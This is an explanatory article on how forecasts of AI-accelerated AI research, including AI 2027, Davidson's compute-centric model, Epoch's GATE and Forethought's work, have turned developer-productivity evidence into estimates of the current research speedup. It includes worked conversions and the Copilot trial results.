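# How forecasts of faster AI research have used evidence on developer productivity

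## What forecasts mean by the current speedup of AI research

AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, set up experiments and help staff interpret the results. If this help speeds up research, the next system arrives sooner and may in turn help more. Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a milestone has to estimate the size of this feedback. The estimate starts from the current speedup, which is how much faster AI research moves today with AI than it would without it.

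The current speedup of AI research is hard to determine because studies of AI and productivity mostly measure something narrower, such as how long a programmer takes to finish a task, how much code a company produces, or how productive employees believe they are. A programmer who works 50% faster does not make AI research 50% faster, and forecasters have used quite different methods to estimate the research speedup from these narrower measurements.

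Two organizations appear throughout this history. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own and, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), how far they automate AI research and development (AI R&D). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 and a numerical model of AI progress that December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presented the numerical model, described how much AI was speeding up researchers' work as "unfortunately unclear", though probably above zero.

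### From one task to the pace of progress

A *task speedup* is how many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without it. A value of 1x means AI has no effect, and a value below 1x means it slows the person down. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the total coding output of a company's engineers. A large speedup on some tasks may not produce a large coding uplift. For example, an engineer may get a fivefold speedup on small scripts and none on a difficult bug, so the overall gain depends on how much time the engineer spends on each kind of work.

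*Labor uplift* covers everything research staff do, including planning, meetings and interpreting results. Ryan Greenblatt defines two versions of it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research (Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic). A company's *serial uplift* is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every employee do everything X times faster. *Parallel uplift* is defined the same way, except that the company instead gets X times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and knowledge, working at normal speed. The same X is worth much less in parallel because extra people have to coordinate and many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Under a square-root rule that some modelers use, quadrupling the staff is worth as much as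 doubling everyone's speed, so "4x productivity" can mean very different gains depending on whether the uplift is serial or parallel.

Research depends on more than staff, so knowing how much faster staff work is not enough to tell how much faster research goes. Forecasters describe the speedup of research with the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how much faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. In *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the documents behind AI 2027, a multiplier of 5x means that a leading company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in five weeks without AI. The comparison assumes the company adds little computing power in either case, so the multiplier includes gains from better algorithms and data but not from bigger clusters of chips.

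*Overall progress* is the growth of AI capabilities from all causes, including bigger computing clusters. Much of the improvement from one generation of models to the next comes from training with more computing power ("compute"), which faster research does not directly increase.

Each of these comparisons needs a definition of "without AI", and writers choose different ones. Greenblatt's thought experiment allows no AI at all, or only systems from 2020. An earlier essay by Greenblatt, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, allowed any AI publicly available in January 2023. Kokotajlo and Lifland remove only AI from after 2024, so their baseline includes the coding assistants of 2024. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still report different multipliers for it.

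The share of code that AI writes does not convert into any of these speedups in an obvious way, because people spend time telling the AI what to write and checking the result. Redwood Research warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial uplift.

### A worked example

Take a company whose research staff spend half their working time on code. AI makes the coding 1.5 times faster and changes nothing else. A week's work used to consist of half a week of coding and half a week of other things. The coding now takes a third of a week, the rest still takes half, and the staff finish in five sixths of the time:

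labor uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.5) = 1.2x

This is a serial uplift, since the same people get through the same work sooner.

The next step needs an assumption about how people and machines combine. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, experiments occupy chips, and a researcher who writes the code in half the time still waits for the run to end. Greenblatt's formula, an instance of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, is

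research speed = (serial labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so a company that doubles both the speed of its staff and its compute for experiments does research twice as fast. If it makes its staff 1.2x as fast but keeps experiment compute fixed, the AI R&D progress multiplier is only 1.2^0.55, or about 1.11x.

Finally, suppose that half of overall progress comes from better software and half from more training compute. Only the software half speeds up:

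overall progress = 0.5 × 1.11 + 0.5 × 1 = about 1.05x

| Quantity | What speeds up | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | one person on one coding task | 1.5x |
| Coding uplift | the engineers' coding output, if their coding hours stay the same | 1.5x |
| Labor uplift (serial) | all the work of the research staff | 1.2x |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | improvement of AI software | 1.11x |
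| Overall progress | AI capabilities from all causes | 1.05x |

Under these assumptions, a 50% gain in coding produces a 5% gain in overall progress. Even instantaneous coding would raise labor uplift to only 2x, the multiplier to about 1.46x and overall progress to about 1.23x.

Those ceilings are a reason not to extend the example far beyond the present. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI which sped up coding about a hundredfold would make research about 5x faster, which is far less than 100x but well above 1.46x. They reasoned that a company would reorganize if coding took almost no time. It could put its compute into the most valuable project without leaving chips idle while people type, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. The example assumes a fixed division of the working week, which leaves out these changes, so it is a fair approximation only while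 AI helps too little to change how the company works.

### Which steps are assumptions

Nearly all the inputs to this calculation are judgments. The assumption that coding takes up half of working time is common but has little evidence behind it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who also used 50%, described the figure as roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, and as substantially uncertain. If coding took up only a third of the time, the labor uplift in the example would be about 1.13x. The example also assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job, which understates the uplift, since AI also helps people to read, write and plan.

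The 1.2x figure also depends on the assumption that staff do the same work as before. When code takes less time to write, people tend to write more of it. METR (2026) therefore separates the speedup on old tasks (those a person would do anyway), the speedup on new tasks (those a person picks knowing that AI is available), and the gain in value. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value is at least as large as the speedup on old tasks and no larger than the speedup on new ones. Staff in the example who keep spending half their hours on code now produce 1.5 times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that output would take them 1.25 times as long, so the gain in value lies between 1.2x and 1.25x.

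The range is narrow here because the speedup is small. In METR's example, a fivefold coding speedup gives 1.67x on old tasks and 3x on new ones. With a speedup that large, the estimate depends heavily on the question a study used. "How long would last week's work have taken you without AI?" asks about new tasks, and the accurate answer can be very large for an engineer who spent the week on tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

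The exponent of 0.55 is also a guess, and it is disputed. Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice of exponent matters more as the labor uplift grows. Across that range, the multiplier in the example varies only from 1.06x to 1.14x, but at a labor uplift of 4x it would vary from about 1.5x to 2.6x.

Holding experiment compute fixed makes it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but companies do not hold it fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute too. Research at that company then accelerates by more than the formula gives for labor alone, and an observer has to decide how much of the difference to credit to AI.

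Estimates of the split between software and training compute vary. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute. Greenblatt put the compute share at three fifths in the earlier essay and at about one third in the later one. The choice makes little difference in the example, where overall progress comes out between 1.04x and 1.07x, but it matters in a forecast where research runs many times faster, because the compute part then limits the overall speedup.

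### Two ways to use a present value

Some forecasts use today's multiplier as the starting point for a projection toward a milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned multipliers to several future systems, including 25x for the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace the best human researchers, and 5x for the superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and at low cost. Their simulation raises the multiplier gradually from one milestone to the next, and a forecast that begins today does the same from the present multiplier.

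An example with invented numbers shows how much the starting multiplier matters. Suppose a milestone with a 5x multiplier is four years of unaided human work away, and the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each unit of that work. A company that starts at 1x reaches the milestone in about 24 months, and one that starts at 1.5x takes about 19. But starting at 1x with a multiplier of 10x at the milestone also takes about 19 months. Better evidence about the current multiplier would therefore only partly narrow such a forecast, because the multiplier at the milestone has a similar effect and no study can measure it yet.

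Other forecasts treat the current value as a point on a trend and extend it. The AI Futures Project did this in its August 2026 update. Its simple model assumes that the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1x doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The starting value affects the forecast date more in this approach. Halving the excess over 1x, for instance by starting from 1.25x instead of 1.5x, delays the milestone by one doubling time. If the excess doubles every five months, starting from 1.1x instead of 1.4x delays the milestone by ten months.

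The method is sensitive to small differences in starting values close to 1x. Starting values of 1.01x and 1.04x produce forecasts ten months apart, and few productivity studies are precise enough to distinguish them. Because the method doubles the excess over 1x, it cannot start from a value of 1x or below. This rules out using a finding that AI slows people down, such as the one METR reported in July 2025 for experienced developers, as the starting point. The forecaster has to find a reason to discount it, average it with other evidence, or decide that newer systems have made it obsolete.

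The two methods also start from different quantities. AI 2027 assigns AI R&D progress multipliers to its milestones, while the trend model of August 2026 uses coding uplift. In the worked example, a multiplier of 1.11x and a coding uplift of 1.5x describe the same company on the same day, so a forecaster who uses a number from one method in the other without converting it makes a sizable error.

### Where the numbers come from

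In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose the tasks on which a developer may use AI, so the comparison between working with and without AI is fair for the tasks in the trial. The main weakness is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Here, developers who expect a lot from AI are less willing to join an experiment that sometimes takes it away.

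Staff surveys are cheap and can collect data from companies where outsiders cannot run trials, but people judge their own speedup badly. METR reports that participants in its early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

Measures of output, such as lines of code per engineer, don't depend on anyone's opinion, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Kwa points out that AI may use more lines for the same function, and that it leads people to take on projects of little value. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks.

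Many of the forecasts' inputs, including the 0.55 exponent, are expert guesses. Experts can draw on private information and weigh all the other evidence at once, but outsiders have few ways to check their guesses.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research itself. It drew on internal evidence that earlier studies lacked, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

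## Takeoff and growth models before AI 2027, 2023 to March 2025

Three influential models from the two years before AI 2027 took no starting value from studies of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from the share of work that AI could automate. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, started from spending on research. A paper that Forethought, another research organization, released the same month started from the point when AI does all AI research.

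A forecaster can leave out the present speedup because the observed pace of progress already includes it. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency every 12 months, and that this is 1.2 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. The doubling time without that help would be 14.4 months, but a forecaster fitting a model to recent history needs only the 12-month figure. The speedup matters once the forecaster applies a future multiplier measured relative to progress without AI. A multiplier of 5x means about 4.2 times today's pace (5 divided by 1.2), so anyone who multiplies today's pace by five counts the present help twice. This error is small when the present speedup is close to 1x.

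### Davidson's model: the share of tasks automated

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The percentages weight tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year.

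The model links automation to the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after one equivalent to 10^36. At each step, the simulation calculates how many tasks AI can automate, how much this adds to hardware and software research, and how much that research raises effective compute for the next step.

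Davidson started from market research estimates of the size of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. World output was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to human labor, so automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion. Davidson therefore concluded that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The main text of the summary cites no experiment with developers. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson again extrapolated AI's economic value from market estimates, and admitted to neither knowing how reliable they were nor understanding their methods.

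To get from automated tasks to faster research, Davidson adapted a standard model from growth economics. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, the amount of research work done per year rises by a factor between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3

The lower value includes only the gain from moving people to the tasks AI hasn't automated. If AI takes over half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others, and output doubles. The upper value also includes the gain from running far more AI workers on the automated tasks than there were humans. How much this helps depends on whether extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's best guess, which was informed by evidence the summary describes as weakly relevant.

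Automating half of research would therefore raise research work by 2x to 8x. The lower figure matches the labor uplift from instantaneous coding in the earlier worked example. The upper figure applies only if abundant code can partly replace other research work, for instance by letting staff test many ideas instead of choosing between them.

The factor is closer to a parallel uplift than a serial one because it comes from having more workers on each task. Davidson separately applied a penalty for adding researchers in parallel and limited progress by the computing power available for experiments, so research progress rises by less than the formula alone would give.

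### How the present value affected Davidson's forecast

Davidson's model comes closest to estimating the current speedup in its limits on how much work AI can already automate. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values and redrew any set which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of R&D. The R&D limit was higher because the model allows AI research to be easier to automate than other work. By Davidson's formula, 5% automation corresponds to 1.05 to 1.17 times as much research work.

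The ceiling, which reflected evidence that AI contributed little in 2023, unexpectedly shortened the forecast transition from 20% to 100% automation. If full automation needs only a little more effective compute than existing systems have used, and the distance from 20% to 100% is large, AI should already have automated a lot. It had not, so the simulation discarded such combinations of assumptions. The median distance fell from four factors of ten to 3.3, and the median transition fell from about five years to about four. Allowing for easier automation of R&D reduced it to about three years.

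A higher ceiling would have readmitted some of the discarded combinations. For a given difficulty of full automation, a larger distance means AI starts helping earlier, so full automation comes sooner, although the transition toward it takes longer. A finding that AI was already speeding up research could therefore have made the forecast date earlier and the forecast transition more gradual.

Most of the acceleration in the model comes late. Ten years before full automation, the median time for software to double in efficiency was 2.9 years. It fell to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 with two years left, and 0.2 with one year left. Growing human investment accounts for some of this acceleration. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation would take about 12 years with rising investment alone, and AI's own contribution cuts this to about five.

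The median date for full automation was 2043. Davidson took the required compute from Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which estimated it by comparison with brains and other biological systems. A second set of simulations, with a much lower compute requirement, gave a median of late 2033. Required compute also came first in Davidson's ranking of the parameters that most affected takeoff speed. The ranking did not include the current level of automation, and a more precise value for it would have done little to resolve the ten-year difference between the two medians.

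Davidson had defined a measure much like labor uplift. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the cognitive output of people and AI combined to the output of people who have no AI developed after 2020. It expresses both as a number of remote human workers, so their ratio is a parallel uplift. One proposed definition of takeoff speed was the time this ratio takes to rise from 2x to 10x. Davidson did not estimate the ratio's value at the time from a productivity study, and described such quantities as mostly not straightforward to measure, "at least not today".

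### GATE: research spending

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates how investment in AI affects the whole economy and how the resulting growth pays for more investment. Its equation for software, before it adds an upper limit on efficiency, is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, or how much useful computation each operation delivers compared with the start of the simulation. I is spending on software research. θ sets how productive that spending is, and a positive φ makes further improvements harder as software gets better. λ determines how much extra spending helps. If λ were 1, doubling the spending would double the growth rate, but at 0.5 it would raise the rate by only about 41%.

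The equation has no separate term for researchers or for AI that helps them. *GATE* explains this as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labor. It also suggests that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. But if a coding assistant made every researcher 20% more productive while spending stayed the same, the growth rate of software in the model would not change unless the user raised θ.

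In *GATE*, AI still speeds up research, but through the economy. As AI automates more tasks, output rises, leaving more to invest in chips and research. The model assumes that a planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. It does not directly account for a gain in researchers' productivity inside an AI company, which could arrive years before any visible effect on world output.

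The model requires a current value for the share of all tasks in the economy that AI has automated. Epoch AI held the other parameters fixed and solved for the value at which compute spending as a share of GDP in the model matched the actual figure. As in Davidson's model, the estimate of current automation is based on spending, and this step uses no measurements of developers.

That share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With full automation at 10^36 operations and a threshold 10,000 times lower, automation would not increase until 10^32. At 10^34, AI would have automated half of the tasks that were not yet automated at the start. A user who believes that AI began to matter earlier can widen the gap between the threshold and full automation, which makes the rise start earlier and more gradual.

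### Forethought: starting at full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether software would improve faster and faster without additional chips once AI had taken over all AI research. Because their analysis begins when human researchers are no longer needed, it does not use the present speedup.

Whether progress speeds up depends instead on the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than compensate for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows.

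In a 2023 model, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which makes r about 1.25. The estimate relied on an assumed software doubling time of 2.5 years and a figure for spending growth described in the summary as "shaky". At this r, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, as Davidson thought possible after full automation, ten take just under six months. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last, and ten would take about two years.

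The historical figure may be too high for this purpose because it comes from a period when companies were also adding chips. If AI researchers had to share a fixed supply of chips, each additional researcher might add less.

Davidson and Houlden later simulated the scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Besides r, the simulation's parameters include the distance to the limits of software improvement, diminishing returns to parallel labor, and an initial speedup. The initial speedup is the gain in software progress when a company deploys AI that fully automates AI research. That gain lay in the future, so a trial of a 2024 coding assistant could not have measured it.

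A model that starts at full automation needs a separate forecast of when full automation will happen. If AI assistance brings that date forward by two years, the intelligence explosion starts two years earlier, but the calculation of what follows can stay the same.

| Model | Starting quantity | Evidence for the present value | AI's help before full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | share of tasks AI can automate | size of the AI market | small at first, then rising with effective compute |
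| *GATE* | research spending and share of tasks automated | spending on compute relative to GDP | indirect, through economic growth and investment |
| Eth and Davidson | full automation of AI research | no present value needed | outside the analysis |

The AI Futures Project raised objections to both Davidson's model and GATE in AI 2027 the following month.

### The productivity studies then available

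In February 2023, four months before Davidson's summary, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers asked recruited developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible and gave only some of them access to Copilot. Those with access took 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3x on the task.

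*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that GitHub's experiment had 95 participants. Writing a small server from scratch suits a coding assistant well because the task is common and self-contained, and does not require understanding a large existing codebase. Peng and colleagues also found differences between participants that suggested Copilot could help people move into software careers. The average result may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on experienced engineers at an AI company. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and another worked at its parent company, Microsoft.

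Companies then ran their own experiments. The same review describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the group with Copilot completed tasks 42.36% faster. If this also means that tasks took 42.36% less time, the task speedup was about 1.7x. In an evaluation at the business data company ZoomInfo, more than 400 developers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions, and 72% were satisfied with it. They found it useful for routine code but weaker on logic specific to the company's products. A speedup can't be calculated from an acceptance rate, since a developer may accept a suggestion and then spend a long time correcting it.

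The evidence with the largest sample came from three field experiments with about 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Researchers randomly assigned access to Copilot and followed the developers in their ordinary jobs. Engineering Enablement's newsletter issue on the trials, *Copilot's impact on productivity*, reports a 26% increase in completed tasks and notes that adoption varied. To measure output, the researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase.

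This design was better suited to estimating coding uplift because it covered developers' actual work. However, pull requests vary in size, and a developer who splits the same work into more of them appears more productive. The 26% gain applies to developers who used the tool, so a company where only half used it would have gained about 13%. The randomized comparison was also too imprecise to show whether the benefit grew as developers got used to Copilot.

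None of the three models took its starting value from these results. The conversion in the earlier worked example, with the same assumptions, roughly shows what the results would have implied.

| Study | Setting | Speedup in coding | Labor uplift | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | one set task | 2.3x | 1.39x | 1.20x |
| ANZ Bank | six-week company experiment | 1.7x | 1.27x | 1.14x |
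| Three field experiments | ordinary work at large companies | 1.26x | 1.12x | 1.06x |

The result of the company trials fits Davidson's ceiling of 5% automation, which allowed between 1.05x and 1.17x as much research work, but the 2.3x speedup from the single-task experiment is too large. If a forecaster had taken 2.3x as typical of all coding, Davidson's formula would have implied that AI had already automated between 10% and 28% of research, and Davidson's simulation would have rejected those parameter values. The company trials were the better guide to ordinary work, and they suggest that leaving out the speedup introduced only a small error at the time. However, they did not include AI researchers, and the conversion assumes that an AI company's engineers would have gained as much as other developers.

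### Interviews with AI researchers

Epoch AI also interviewed AI researchers about their work and how they expected automation to affect it (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, which they thought required reasoning, originality and reliability that AI lacked. They expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding, through better assistants or autonomous agents.

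These answers gave some support to Davidson's assumption that AI research would be easier to automate than the general economy, but only for engineering work. They also supported using coding studies as early evidence, because the researchers expected to see an effect in coding first. Most participants told Owen that AI able to solve the existing tests of engineering skill would significantly accelerate AI R&D. This was a prediction about more capable systems, and it did not quantify the effect of those in use in 2024. Owen (2024) also reported in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* that the researchers disagreed substantially about when AI would automate their work.

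By then, AI companies were describing their own use of AI. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another interview study, cites OpenAI employees who said the company's o1 model had written pull requests for its codebase. It also cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. If that quarter had taken Google's engineers no time and the rest had taken as long as before, coding uplift would have been about 1.33x. If prompting the AI and checking its output had taken them as long as writing the code, uplift would have been 1x, meaning no speedup.

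## AI 2027 and its estimate of the current speedup, April 2025

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, and a panel beside the text shows how much AI accelerates research at each date. For April 2025, the panel gave an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.13x. The research behind the scenario assigned a multiplier of 5x to the AI that OpenBrain builds by March 2027, and 2,000x to the AI it builds by December 2027.

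Two supplements contain the calculations. The timelines supplement forecasts when a company will build a superhuman coder, and its calculation requires an estimate of the current speedup. The takeoff supplement forecasts how quickly superintelligence will follow that coder. The team worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel. Kokotajlo later recalled that the takeoff work had informed the scenario's milestones and multipliers, but that the team had used both forecasts mostly to check a story it already found plausible.

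### Multipliers for future systems

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional hardware. Their simulation then applied the rising multiplier to this work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Simulated time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
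| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000x | | |

A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. With the multipliers applied, more than a century of human work takes about a year. The estimates are very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the step estimated at 19 years.

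The 25x figure came mainly from small surveys. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their research to 60% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work depends more on compute. Staff who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time, so by this reasoning they would make progress only about 7x faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and reduced the estimate somewhat because copies of one AI would share its blind spots. The result was 26x.

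The factor of 2.5 relied on answers from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25x faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. A separate calculation used interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24x.

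Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speedup from a superintelligent AI researcher by extrapolating beyond the human range. The friends had attributed a 3.25x difference to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Two further jumps of that size multiply the speedup by about 10, from 25x to 250x. Multiplying that by roughly 8 gives 2,000x for artificial superintelligence.

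### How guesses about experiments produced 5x

The timelines supplement also depends on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5x, because its simulated speedup ends at that value. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 5x on the gains they expected a company to make by reorganizing its experiments around almost unlimited coding labor, and they guessed a range for each gain.

| Effect | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
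| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8x to 1x |

The largest factor depends on how companies now divide their chips. Suppose the best team gets 20% of a company's compute. Giving it all of the compute would speed it up by perhaps only 1.5x, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If the next experiment were ready almost at once, the team might go nearly 5x faster.

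Multiplying the middle of each range gives 5.8x. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the 90% range at 3.4x to 10x and settled on 5x, which they described as just a guess. They saw a reason to go higher, because a superhuman coder would probably also help to choose experiments, which the list leaves out. They also saw a reason to go lower, because extending the same method to the superhuman AI researcher gave 417x, which they found too high to believe.

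The interviews with the five employees also suggest that multiplying separate factors produces numbers that are too high. When asked directly how much faster progress would be if their company had 30 AI copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed, the employees gave answers averaging about 5x. Their estimates of the separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, multiplied to an average of 14x. This discrepancy, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reported themselves, is a reason to treat 5x as uncertain in both directions, since the low ends of the five ranges multiply to 1.9x and the high ends to 18x.

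### The present value

The starting value in the timelines supplement was also a guess. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reported Nikola Jurkovic's view that AI researchers' use of the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The simulation turned this range into a median multiplier of about 1.1x.

Lifland and Jurkovic cited no study of developer productivity for this range, although the Copilot experiments were available. Their main empirical sources were METR's time horizon measurements and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI systems with human experts. Both sources measure what AI can do by itself rather than how much faster a researcher works with it.

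In the supplement's one conversion from productivity to progress, Lifland and Jurkovic imagined an AI that matched the best humans on RE-Bench and raised many researchers' productivity by 50%. After allowing for limited compute, they thought this might make algorithmic progress 15% faster. In the formula from the earlier worked example, that corresponds to an exponent on labor of about 0.34, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55. The compute survey in the takeoff supplement implies an exponent of about 0.6, which would make progress about 28% faster for the same 50% gain in productivity. The two supplements therefore rest on different assumptions about how much compute limits research.

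The AI Futures Project had also surveyed a few researchers at leading AI companies. The survey was mainly about differences between human researchers, but it included an optional question about how much AI assistance was currently multiplying the whole company's productivity on algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI from after 2022. The project reported a median of 1.15x from four answers in late 2024.

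Lifland later listed five answers, received between November 2024 and March 2025: 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The median is 1.2x. The lowest came from someone who no longer worked at a leading company. Five answers are too few to rule out much, but four of them were well below 2x.

The scenario's panel showed even less, only 1.05x for December 2024. A reader asked about the difference soon after publication, and Lifland offered several explanations:

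- The panel's baseline left out only AI from after 2023, so the help that researchers already had from 2023 systems did not count as a gain.
- Researchers tend to underestimate how much a gain in labor shrinks when experiments still have to wait for compute. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between labor and progress.
- The project gave weight to its own opinions as well as the survey.

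Lifland did not remember the exact procedure. The team had probably estimated the panel's figures mostly independently and used the survey as a check. It had not spent much time on the early values.

Respondents' confusion between labor uplift and progress could account for most of the gap. If all the respondents had mistakenly reported labor uplift, Greenblatt's exponent would convert 1.15x into a progress multiplier of about 1.08x. But some had presumably made the adjustment already, and correcting their answers again would make the estimate too low.

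Both figures are close to what the Copilot experiments would have implied, although the project hadn't used the productivity research of the time. The conversion in the previous section gave 1.06x for the three large field experiments and 1.14x for the trial at ANZ Bank. This is weak support for the project's figures, since those trials tested older tools on developers who were not doing AI research.

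The same reader thought the true multiplier was closer to 2x, and cited conversations, including one with a researcher who reported getting 2 to 10 times as much done and one with the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Another participant pointed to a March 2025 discussion in which most programmers had reported much smaller gains. Nobody in the exchange had a controlled measurement of the multiplier. Lifland gave more weight to researchers at leading AI companies, whose work depends more on compute, but accepted that repeating the survey might now produce a median of around 1.33x.

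### The path from 2025 to 2027

The panel's values for 2025 and the multipliers for the later milestones give the scenario's path, which the AI Futures Project graded in 2026.

| Date | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05x |
| April 2025 | 1.13x |
| August 2025 | 1.21x |
| December 2025 | 1.30x |
| March 2027 | 5x |
| August 2027 | 25x |
| November 2027 | 250x |
| December 2027 | 2,000x |

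In AI 2027, the multiplier rises by only 0.08 or 0.09 every four months during 2025. To reach 5x by March 2027, its excess over 1x then has to double about every four months, growing from 0.3 to 4 in 15 months. An observer in 2025 could have confirmed the early values without learning much about whether the later acceleration would happen.

### How the timelines model filled in the middle

The timelines model needed a multiplier for every moment between the present and the superhuman coder. In the published code, the multiplier grew by a constant percentage with each unit of progress:

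multiplier = start × (end / start)^(share of the work done)

The "work" is the total progress needed to reach the superhuman coder, measured in months at the 2024 pace. The multiplier starts at 1.15x and ends at 5x, and halfway through the work it is the square root of 1.15 × 5, or about 2.4x.

The model applied this multiplier only to algorithmic progress, which it counted as half of overall progress. The other half came from computing power and continued at its usual pace, at least until 2029. At the halfway point, overall progress was therefore (2.4 + 1) / 2, or 1.7, times as fast as in 2024.

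Suppose the superhuman coder is 48 months away at the 2024 pace. If the multiplier stayed at 1.15x, the work would take about 45 months. If it rose to 5x by the published rule, the work would take about 29. Nearly all of the reduction comes from speedups that no company had yet experienced. The model included them because it used a guessed multiplier for the superhuman coder and a rule for how the multiplier would rise to that level.

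The starting value has little effect on this result. Starting at 1x gives about 30 months, and starting at 1.3x gives about 28. Raising the final multiplier from 5x to 8.5x has a larger effect, reducing the total to about 25 months. In the timelines model, Lifland used a median of 8.5x for the superhuman coder and Jurkovic used 5.5x, both above the 5x in the takeoff supplement.

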